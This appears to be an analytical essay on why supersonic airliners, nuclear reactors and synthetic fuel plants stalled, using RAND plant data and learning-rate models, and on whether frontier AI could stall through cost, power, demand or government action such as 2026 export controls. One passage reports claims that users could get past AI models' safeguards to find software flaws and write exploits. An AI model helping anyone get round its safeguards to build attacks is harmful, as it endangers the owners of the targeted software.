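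New plants also produced less than their owners had planned. Companies usually assumed that a plant would run at 85% to 95% of its design capacity. In the second half-year after start-up, 43 plants averaged 72%, and 22 of them had not reached 85%. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%.

Four measures explained 90% of the differences in output:

output (% of design capacity) = 85.8 - 9.7 × new steps + 0.33 × B - 4.1 × W - 17.9 (if the plant handles solids)

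W is a score from 0 to 5 for how much trouble waste caused during development. B is the percentage of the plant's heat and mass balance equations that engineers could take from earlier plants. These equations describe the amounts of material and energy entering and leaving each step, and engineers use them to size each piece of equipment. Without data from an earlier plant, they must calculate the flows from theory or guess, and an error near the start of the process affects every later step.

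A plant that handles only liquids, with one new step, a B of 70 and a W of 2, should run at about 91% of capacity. A plant that handles solids, with four new steps, a B of 25 and a W of 3, should run at about 25%.

The 15 plants that handled solids averaged 49% of capacity, compared with 84% for the 28 others. Merrow and colleagues suspected that engineers understood the behaviour of solids much less well than that of liquids and gases. In *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology*, Merrow (1986) later traced the trouble mainly to physical and mechanical problems, such as moving the material and wear on the equipment, rather than to the chemistry. A process can therefore work in a laboratory and still fail in a plant.

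The equations probably look more accurate than they are. Merrow and colleagues chose the variables from a long list because they fitted these plants, and did not test them on others. Company engineers also scored the difficulties with impurities and waste after the plants were running, so they may have remembered more trouble at plants that turned out badly. The averages are bad too, however, and they don't depend on the equations.

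Low output raises a plant's cost per unit because the owner must recover the same investment from fewer units. In one of the study's examples, a $1.6 billion shale plant designed for 50,000 barrels a day had to sell oil at just under $40 a barrel to earn a 15% return if it ran at 85% of capacity, and at more than $60 if it ran at 50%.

This also means a second plant can be much cheaper to run than the first. If output rises from 50% to 85% of capacity, the capital cost per barrel falls by 41%, even if the second plant costs as much to build. Hess found that companies typically took four or five years to fix the basic problems in an innovative plant. Some of the learning in Merrow's later data may therefore be recovery from a bad start, and a company that compares the second plant with the original forecast may see no gain.

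Merrow and colleagues set conditions for this recovery. The company has to wait for the first plant to run before it designs the second, pass on what it learned, and resist adding unnecessary improvements that bring new uncertainties. EDF violated the last condition with its final series of reactors. Many chemical companies also failed to learn from their forecasting errors. Estimates did not improve over about 12 years, partly because some companies kept no usable records and others treated each failure as a one-off.

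### Synthetic fuels in the United States

Synthetic fuels are substitutes for oil and natural gas, usually made from coal or oil shale, a rock containing solid organic matter. Producers can react coal with steam and oxygen to make a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which a catalyst turns into liquid fuel, or they can force hydrogen into the coal at high pressure. Shale yields oil when crushed and heated. Germany fuelled much of its air force with synthetic fuel in the Second World War, so the chemistry was known to work.

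A synthetic fuel plant has most of the features that predicted trouble in the RAND study. The shale plant in the cost example would process 24 million tons of rock a year, most of which would become waste.

Early cost estimates for these plants were also too low. Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979) examined ten energy plant projects in *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*. Cost estimates had risen sharply for all ten, and three of the four plants that companies had built performed poorly. In *Constraints on the Commercialization of Oil Shale*, Merrow (1978) put the cost of shale oil at about 50% above the world oil price. Oil prices then nearly doubled in real terms by 1980, which should have made shale oil profitable, but cost estimates for synthetic fuels had also been rising much faster than inflation. The $40 a barrel in the 1981 example was still above the 1980 crude oil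 price of about $34.

Weiss, Ball and Barbera noted in *Shale oil* that high costs kept companies from producing, although the companies complained most often about permits, changing environmental rules, water rights and lawsuits.

In June 1980, after the Iranian revolution disrupted oil supplies, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which could guarantee loans and promise a minimum price for a plant's output. The law set targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992, more than a tenth of American oil use, with expected spending of up to $88 billion. Companies built only a handful of plants, and three of the projects failed for different reasons.

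Exxon abandoned its Colony shale project in Colorado in May 1982, putting more than 2,000 people out of work. The project's estimated cost had passed $5 billion. Oil still sold for over $30 a barrel, but its price had stopped rising, and Exxon had planned the project expecting much more expensive oil.

Union Oil finished a shale plant in Colorado in 1983 with a design capacity of 10,000 barrels a day. Mechanical problems kept it from shipping any oil until late 1986. By the time the company closed it in 1991, it had produced about 4.5 million barrels, little more than a quarter of its capacity since the first shipment. The government had guaranteed a price of more than $40 a barrel, so cheap oil can't have been the main cause of the low output.

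The Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which turned coal into a substitute for natural gas, worked well from soon after it opened in 1984. It used a type of gasifier that South Africa had used for decades, so it had fewer unproven steps. But the plant cost about $2 billion to build, and after gas prices fell it could cover its running costs but not the cost of construction. In 1985 its owners defaulted on a government-guaranteed loan of about $1.5 billion, and the government took the plant over. A utility cooperative bought it in 1988 for $85 million and a share of future income, and kept it running for decades.

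Congress took back most of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's money in December 1985 and closed it in April 1986. The Congressional Research Service's *Developments in Oil Shale* attributes the end of the effort to the rapid fall in oil prices and the development of new oil fields outside the Middle East. Imported oil cost American refiners about $37 a barrel in 1981, $27 in 1985 and $14 in 1986. The steepest fall came slightly too late to explain the vote, but by 1985 the price had already dropped almost 40% after inflation. The corporation also had critics who disliked its management or thought the government should not subsidise fuel.

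### When the rival product gets cheaper

Wright's law shows why the price of oil mattered so much. Suppose the first shale plant made oil for $60 a barrel, the cost in the RAND example at half capacity. Suppose also that each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by 15%, the rate that Merrow's 1989 formula gives for a six-step process with a solid raw material and a liquid product. To match the 1980 oil price of $34, shale needed

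ln(60/34) / -ln(0.85) = 3.5 doublings

That means about 11 plants' worth of production, which the government could have subsidised. In 1986 oil cost about $10.50 at 1980 prices. Matching that price would have taken 10.7 doublings, or the output of about 1,700 plants. If each produced 50,000 barrels a day, they would have made more oil than the world was using.

Even this is probably too favorable to shale. Merrow and colleagues warned against assuming large learning effects on the cost of building synthetic fuel plants, and mining and moving the rock may have put a floor under costs, as coal did for electricity.

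How many times cumulative output doubles depends on the rival's price as much as on the new technology's cost. Shale oil could have become 15% cheaper with each doubling, in line with Wright's law, and still never have found a buyer. Most of the chemicals Lieberman studied didn't face this problem to the same degree, because a customer who needs a particular chemical often has no close substitute. Synthetic fuel does the same job as ordinary fuel, so customers have no reason to pay extra for it.

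The high oil prices that had made synthetic fuels attractive were also part of the reason oil prices later fell. Drivers bought smaller cars, power stations switched to other fuels, and oil companies developed fields in the North Sea and Alaska. These responses reduced demand for Middle Eastern oil while engineers were still working on the first synthetic fuel plants. In RAND's example, a shale plant takes six years to build. Investors therefore had to bet on the price of oil many years ahead, even though a price high enough to justify a plant also encouraged others to use less oil and develop new fields.

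### South Africa and China

South Africa has a lot of coal and almost no oil, and other countries restricted its oil supplies because of apartheid. The state set up Sasol, which began making fuel from coal in 1955. It opened two much larger plants at Secunda in 1980 and 1982, with a combined capacity of about 150,000 barrels a day. When oil prices collapsed, the government protected Sasol's income, and the plants kept running. They kept running after the support ended because the money to build them had already been spent.

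Sasol succeeded in keeping the technology in use but not in spreading it. The company never built another plant of this kind in South Africa, and dropped its plan for one, called Mafutha, before construction began. Decades of experience made the old plants cheaper to run but did not make a new one an obvious investment.

China has pursued coal-to-liquids for a similar reason, since it has plenty of coal and imports most of its oil. The state-owned company Shenhua started a direct liquefaction plant in Inner Mongolia at the end of 2008. In 2016 a plant in Ningxia began production with a capacity of about 4 million tonnes a year, less than 1% of the oil China was using. The government has at times held the industry back, stopping most other projects in 2008, partly because the process uses a lot of water and releases a lot of carbon dioxide.

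Both governments were paying for security of supply, which the market price of oil doesn't include. Such payments can keep plants open when oil is cheap, but other countries have little reason to build their own unless they also fear losing access to oil. The same seems to hold for oil shale. The EMD Oil Shale Committee (2014), a group of American petroleum geologists, reported new production capacity in Estonia and China and greater urgency in countries with less conventional energy.

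American interest in making liquid fuels from coal returned when oil prices rose after 2003, according to RAND's *Producing Liquid Fuels from Coal* (2008). By then companies had lost about two decades in which they might have improved the process. Bartis (2007), a RAND researcher, told Congress he knew of no company with enough technical information to justify building a first commercial shale plant. Firms were still developing and evaluating processes 25 years after Exxon abandoned Colony.

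## What the stalled technologies share, and whether AI shares it

Supersonic airliners, nuclear reactors and synthetic fuel plants all worked, but each stalled for several reasons at once. The table compares the reasons.

| | Supersonic airliners | Nuclear reactors | Synthetic fuel plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Wave drag: about four times a 747's fuel per seat | None that keeps costs high | None known, though solids are hard to move and wear out equipment |
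| Unit size | One aircraft, roughly £1 billion with its share of development | One reactor, usually several billion dollars | One plant, $2 billion to $5 billion |
| Design complexity | High | High, and rising as sizes and rules changed | High, with many steps new at full scale |
| Input costs | Fuel mattered for cheap seats, little for Concorde's fares | Cheap uranium, expensive labour and interest | Cheap coal and shale, expensive handling |
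| Demand | Too few passengers at the fare | Well below forecasts after 1973 | Huge for fuel, none at a higher price |
| Rival product | Ordinary jets, with falling fares | Coal and gas, later wind and solar | Crude oil, which fell in price |
| Regulation | Ban over American land from 1973 | Changed during construction in the US, stable in France | Permits and water rights slowed projects |
| Public opposition | Campaigns over noise and ozone | Strong in several countries | Some lawsuits, and critics of the subsidies |

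Two of the technologies in the table look much the same in every column. The buyer had to commit to one very expensive unit, and a rival product did nearly the same job for less. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), the research group AI Impacts quotes estimates that electricity in the United States cost $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour from a new nuclear plant and $44 to $73 from a gas plant. Large units also take years to build, and in all three cases the market changed in the meantime. Concorde carried its first passengers 13 years after the treaty that launched the project.

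The technologies differ in the other rows. Only Concorde faced a physical constraint that permanently raised its cost per seat. Regulators affected American reactors much more than synthetic fuels, which the government was paying companies to make.

Three stalled technologies are too few to show that large units and cheap rivals cause stalls. The Boeing 747 was also huge and complicated, but it sold well. Several researchers have looked for an explanation in much larger sets of technologies.

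### Unit size

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared energy technologies of all sizes. It calls a technology granular if its units are small, cheap and easy to replicate, and lumpy if they are large, expensive and hard to divide. Technologies with larger units had lower learning rates, and unit size accounted for about a third of the differences in those rates. Because part of any fall in cost comes from building bigger units, the paper also calculated the rates by counting units instead of capacity. Size still accounted for about a third of the differences.

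One gigawatt of capacity takes a single reactor or 2.5 million 400-watt solar panels. A manufacturer that made all those panels would go through 21 doublings of output from its first panel. Even at a learning rate of 10%, the last panel would cost about 11% as much as the first.

Coal power is the best counterexample. Wilson and colleagues note that larger plants account for almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. Cars also fit badly, because they are fairly small units but spread slowly, since they needed new roads and new ways of living. Reactor costs rose sharply as more were built, but reactors still spread where governments backed them.

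Wilson and colleagues also report negative learning for equipment that removes sulphur from power station smoke. Weber and Snowden-Swan found a learning rate of 12% for the same kind of equipment, so some of the underlying data are shaky. Unit size leaves two-thirds of the variation unexplained, so it gives only a reasonable first guess about a new technology.

### Design complexity and customisation

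McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, explain slow learning by how the parts of a design affect one another. The team included all three authors of the coal study. In their model, changing one part alters the cost of d parts, counting itself. An engineer picks a part at random, tries a new version of it and keeps the change only if the affected parts together become cheaper. In the simplest case, each time their combined cost halves, the next improvement becomes 2^d times harder to find. After t attempts, the total cost c follows

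c(t) ∝ t^(-1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. This is Wright's law with attempts in place of units produced. With γ at 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts if d is 1, eight times as many if d is 3, and 1,024 times as many if d is 10. The matching learning rates are 50%, 21% and 7%.

The total number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement. A machine with a million loosely connected parts can improve faster than one with fifty parts that all affect one another. If some parts are harder to improve than others, they eventually make up most of the cost, which may then fall in occasional large steps.

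McNerney and colleagues proposed ways to test the model but did not carry them out. The model can't produce a rising cost, because its engineer rejects every change that would raise it. It can explain why reactor builders learned slowly, but not why reactors became more expensive in the United States and France, where regulators and planners made changes for reasons other than cost. Complexity also doesn't distinguish Concorde from ordinary airliners, which are complicated too but became much cheaper to fly.

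Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt added customisation as another factor in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020). They compared 12 low-carbon technologies, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination* (2020). If a product has to be adapted to each site, much of what engineers learn at one site is useless at the next. A solar panel is the same in India and Switzerland, but a plant that burns farm waste has to suit the local waste.

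In an interview with Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt judged a technology's complexity by whether upgrading one part means changing others, and whether you know how. A phone takes a bigger battery without trouble, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart. Schmidt added that some complexity in the manufacturing process seems to help. A stone axe takes about five steps to make, which leaves little to improve, whereas a solar panel takes hundreds.

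Customisation doesn't easily explain France's rising nuclear costs, because EDF built its reactors in standard series. Concorde was a standard design too. South Korea's utility reported falling costs for its reactors despite their complexity, though nobody has audited its figures. Customisation better explains synthetic fuel plants, whose design depends on the coal or rock they process.

Researchers have begun to use these theories for forecasts. Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated that fusion power plants, which are very large and complex, would have learning rates of 2% to 8%. Existing projections assume 8% to 20%. After ten doublings, costs would fall to 82% of their original level at a 2% learning rate and to 11% at a 20% rate. Nobody has built a commercial fusion plant, so it will be a long time before these forecasts can be tested.

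### Technologies that people chose not to use

Sometimes a technology stays rare because people decide against it. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts summarises three such cases studied by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger: nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet deliberately, for example by reflecting sunlight) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but opposition from scientists and campaigners has stopped even small experiments.

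Regulators get the blame if they approve something that goes wrong and little credit if it goes well, so they lean towards refusal. Accidents also shape opinion for decades. Italy held a referendum the year after Chernobyl and closed all four of its reactors by 1990. Germany decided to phase out nuclear power after Fukushima. Blocking a technology also keeps it expensive and unproven, which opponents can cite as reasons to keep blocking it.

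AI Impacts attributes the extreme cost of American reactors to safety rules. It reports that reactors started in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those started in the 1960s. French reactor costs at least doubled under stable rules, so regulation can't be the whole explanation. Restraint explains even less of why synthetic fuels stalled, and only part of why Concorde did, since the ban on overland supersonic flight still allowed Atlantic routes.

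AI Impacts says its biggest doubt is that nobody may have stood to gain much personally from the unused technologies. For example, a drug company that ran a challenge trial could have saved many lives without earning much more money. AI companies earn money from each customer, so they are more tempted to continue.

### Copies, chips and gigawatts

AI has several kinds of unit, and they differ greatly in size. A copy of a finished model is a file that costs almost nothing to make. The chip that runs it costs tens of thousands of dollars, and manufacturers produce it in bulk. Buyers spent roughly $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, which would be about five or six million chips at $30,000 to $40,000 each. Model copies and chips are both granular by Wilson and colleagues' measure.

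The largest data centres, by contrast, are single projects approaching a gigawatt, about the output of a large reactor. Epoch AI puts the cost of a gigawatt at $38 billion, far more than any of the three stalled technologies cost per unit. But a data centre consists mostly of identical racks, so its owner can switch on part of it while builders finish the rest, as with a solar farm. In a study of 350 electricity projects, Wilson and colleagues found that the risk of cost overruns tended to rise with size for nuclear, hydroelectric and fuel-burning plants but to fall with size for wind and solar farms.

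A frontier training run is lumpier, because thousands of chips have to work on one job and the developer sells nothing until the job is finished. It could go wrong like the pioneer chemical plants in the RAND study. Unlike the companies that built those plants, though, developers can train a series of small models first and use scaling laws to predict how a large one will do. In RAND's data, plants performed much better when engineers had figures from earlier plants to work from. But predicting the loss doesn't tell developers what the model will be able to do, so a very expensive run can still disappoint.

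AI developers can also try new designs more often than reactor builders could. EDF's reactors took five to ten years each, while Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. In McNerney and colleagues' model, cost depends on the number of attempts, so a technology with a complex design can still improve quickly if attempts are cheap and frequent. The model's random search describes AI research poorly, because researchers choose what to try, but the number of attempts probably still matters. Memory, which makes up a growing share of chip component costs, looks like one of the model's bottlenecks.

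Customisation hardly affects the cost of making AI, because a bank and a hospital can rent the same model. Most of the customisation happens on the customer's side, where it delays adoption.

No known physical law constrains AI as wave drag constrained Concorde. The nearest equivalent is the scaling law, under which doubling the training compute removes only about a tenth of the remaining avoidable loss. That makes the next model expensive, but it doesn't keep existing models expensive, as wave drag did with every supersonic seat for as long as the aircraft flew.

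### Demand and rivals

Concorde's makers forecast 350 sales but sold or gave away 14 aircraft. For now, by contrast, demand for AI computation is growing faster than supply. Competition between developers has also helped push down the price of using models.

Synthetic fuels stalled when oil got cheaper, because drivers bought oil and companies made almost no synthetic fuel. But when one AI developer undercuts another, customers still buy AI and cumulative output keeps growing, so a price war can ruin a company while helping the technology spread.

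Frontier models do compete with last year's models, which sell for a fraction of the price. Airlines turned down Boeing's Sonic Cruiser because ordinary jets were fast enough. If most AI customers likewise decide that a cheap model is good enough, the revenue that pays for the next expensive one will disappear. Customers with tasks that keep benefiting from better models, such as long software projects, would go on paying, and the leaders' growing revenue suggests there are many of them. But those figures cover only a few years of fast growth, so they are weak evidence of what customers will do once cheap models can handle a week's work.

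### Power and neighbours

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, but a data centre can't run without it. The British magazine Prospect reports waits of five to seven years for new gas turbines. That is about as long as RAND expected a shale plant to take, and much longer than a generation of models lasts. Developers have other options, including a limited number of existing plants, such as the reactor that Microsoft arranged to have restarted at Three Mile Island.

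Local people may also refuse to accept data centres or the plants that power them. Prospect describes health worries near the generators that power a data centre owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that public opposition could hold up plans to power data centres with new reactors, partly because the host communities gain little directly. AI would then face some of nuclear power's problems. Faster, Please!, a strongly pro-growth newsletter, complains in *The axis of US decline* that the same activists now oppose data centres, AI and nuclear power.

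Opposition to nuclear power began locally. In AI Impacts' account, protesters stopped a reactor from being built at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, and campaigns like theirs grew into national organisations. These organisations never defeated nuclear power outright in Congress, but the rules became stricter and utilities stopped ordering reactors.

Blocking a data centre has less effect than blocking a reactor or an air route, because the company can build elsewhere, even abroad, and serve the same customers over the internet. Supersonic flights from New York to Los Angeles, by contrast, had to cross the country in between. Local opposition will therefore mostly delay data centres or move them to other sites, unless it spreads to many places at once. It affects the largest training runs more, because they need a great deal of power in one place or a few closely linked ones, and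 so have fewer possible sites.

### Permission

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that expressly disclaims any power to require licences for models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that three agencies had 60 days to create classified tests of models' cyber abilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the order's voluntary arrangement, participating developers give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some people in the industry wanted 14.

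Those waits are long compared with the lead they affect. Followers match the best models after about four to seven months, so a 30-day wait is between a seventh and a quarter of the lead, and a 90-day wait would be between two-fifths and three-quarters. A leader loses less of its lead if it would have spent the month testing anyway, as the leading companies often do.

Ten days later the Commerce Department took a much blunter measure. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the reported background, in which another American company told officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use their ability to find unknown software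 flaws and write attacks that exploit them.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June the government let it offer Mythos 5 again, but only to some "trusted" American organisations, according to Aaj News' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and customers had both back the next day, 19 days after the letter.

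The legal basis is doubtful. Mayer Brown says the department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its parameters or source code, as a controlled technology. In the letter, the department also counted using a model over the internet as an export, which conflicts with three of its own published opinions. A bill before Congress would grant the power that the department claimed in the letter. A customer with staff in Canada sued. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

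Nineteen days is far shorter than the 53 years for which the United States banned supersonic flight over land. But the FAA needed about three years to turn its proposal into a ban, whereas one letter cut off all customers' access to two of the world's most capable models almost immediately. None of the stalled technologies depended on permission that a government could withdraw so fast. An investor putting $38 billion into a data centre would want to know how often such a withdrawal might happen.

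Companies also restrict their own models. Anthropic had already limited Mythos Preview to approved users in April, before the government stepped in.

Developers could also cause a deliberate stall by agreeing not to build models beyond some level of capability, but nearly every leading developer would need to take part. On the trends measured this year, Chinese developers would reach that level within about a year and could then continue past it if they had not joined.

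### Stopping the next model and stopping a copy

The June 2026 measures applied to access to finished models and did not prevent Anthropic from training another. A reader's comment on *What we've learned so far from our Technological Temptations project* compares AI with drug development, where regulators control the research process as well as the product. A product rule might forbid a company to release a model that helps with crimes, but a research rule forbidding it to have such a model at any point in training would be much harder to write and check.

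Stopping the next capability is still easier in some ways, because very few organisations can afford a frontier training run. Each run needs enormous data centres full of chips from a handful of suppliers. AI Impacts thinks the lessons of nuclear power will carry over to AI better if powerful models need large, easily tracked facilities. But it notes that an inspector can recognise a reactor under construction, while a data centre training a model may look just like one updating a search engine.

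A capability that many people have already copied is nearly impossible to withdraw. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the company or its partners controlled the computers it ran on, but nobody could do the same to an open-weight model with similar abilities. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption software in the 1990s and gave up within about five years (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *The future of AI is already written*).

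The three stalled technologies did not have this problem. Even if every country had known exactly how to build a Concorde, each would still have had to pay for the aircraft, so a halt in construction also stopped use from spreading. With AI, the number of users could keep rising even if training stopped completely.

AI Impacts adds that the harm from earlier technologies mostly grew with the number of units, so two reactors are about twice as worrying as one. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, a policy that stopped most dangerous projects, as nuclear policy has in some countries, would not be enough.

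### The case that AI is unlike all three

Barnett and colleagues argue that a technology is easy to restrain only when something else does the same job nearly as well and nearly as cheaply. Countries could give up nuclear power because they had coal, gas and hydroelectricity. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They think advanced AI is like nuclear weapons in this respect, because a country that refused it would fall far behind the others. Barnett and colleagues run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have an interest in persuading people that automation is inevitable.

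The argument from substitutes fits the table well, since all three stalled technologies had a substitute. Most of the other differences also suggest that AI is less likely to stall. Chip makers and token sellers repeat their work millions of times, demand is strong, and copies are almost free.

Nuclear weapons are a weaker example than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Borretti notes in *On Inevitability* that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted them, and none has them today. Countries gave up an irreplaceable weapon, although some had allies who would protect them. Geoengineering may be another exception, though its benefits would be global and wouldn't give any one country a quick advantage. Barnett and colleagues also discount human cloning, arguing that it would take decades to bring benefits. Drago rejects their determinism in *Technocalvinism* and thinks people can choose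 to develop some kinds of AI ahead of others.

### The case that AI could stall at the frontier

Borretti's own argument starts with the same small group of researchers moving between a few companies that use the same methods. He thinks those companies have little political power to resist regulation, and asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" The companies have since grown rich enough that they may no longer be politically weak, but the June letter supports his view that a government can easily act.

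Frontier AI could also stall for economic reasons, without government action. The cost of a frontier training run has been growing 3.5-fold a year, and each run is a single large bet on future customers, much like a shale plant. If investors lost confidence, the power didn't arrive, or customers settled for cheaper models, the leading developers would stop raising their spending. All three could happen together, because a delay in power postpones revenue and makes lenders nervous, just as slow demand and long delays made each other worse for nuclear utilities.

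I think a stall of this kind is quite possible, and much more likely than a halt in the spread of what already exists. After Concorde retired in 2003, nobody could buy a supersonic ticket. If frontier training stopped, though, customers would keep access to the best models already on sale, followers would probably match them within a year or so, and prices would keep falling.

Prices might fall more slowly if the big training runs ended. The price of a fixed capability has recently dropped about fivefold a year for customers who switch to the cheapest model, or tenfold in 17 months. If algorithmic progress ended along with the training runs, and only hardware kept improving at 1.5-fold a year, a tenfold drop would take nearly six years. It may take even longer, because chipmakers fund each new design with the money that AI companies spend on the last one.
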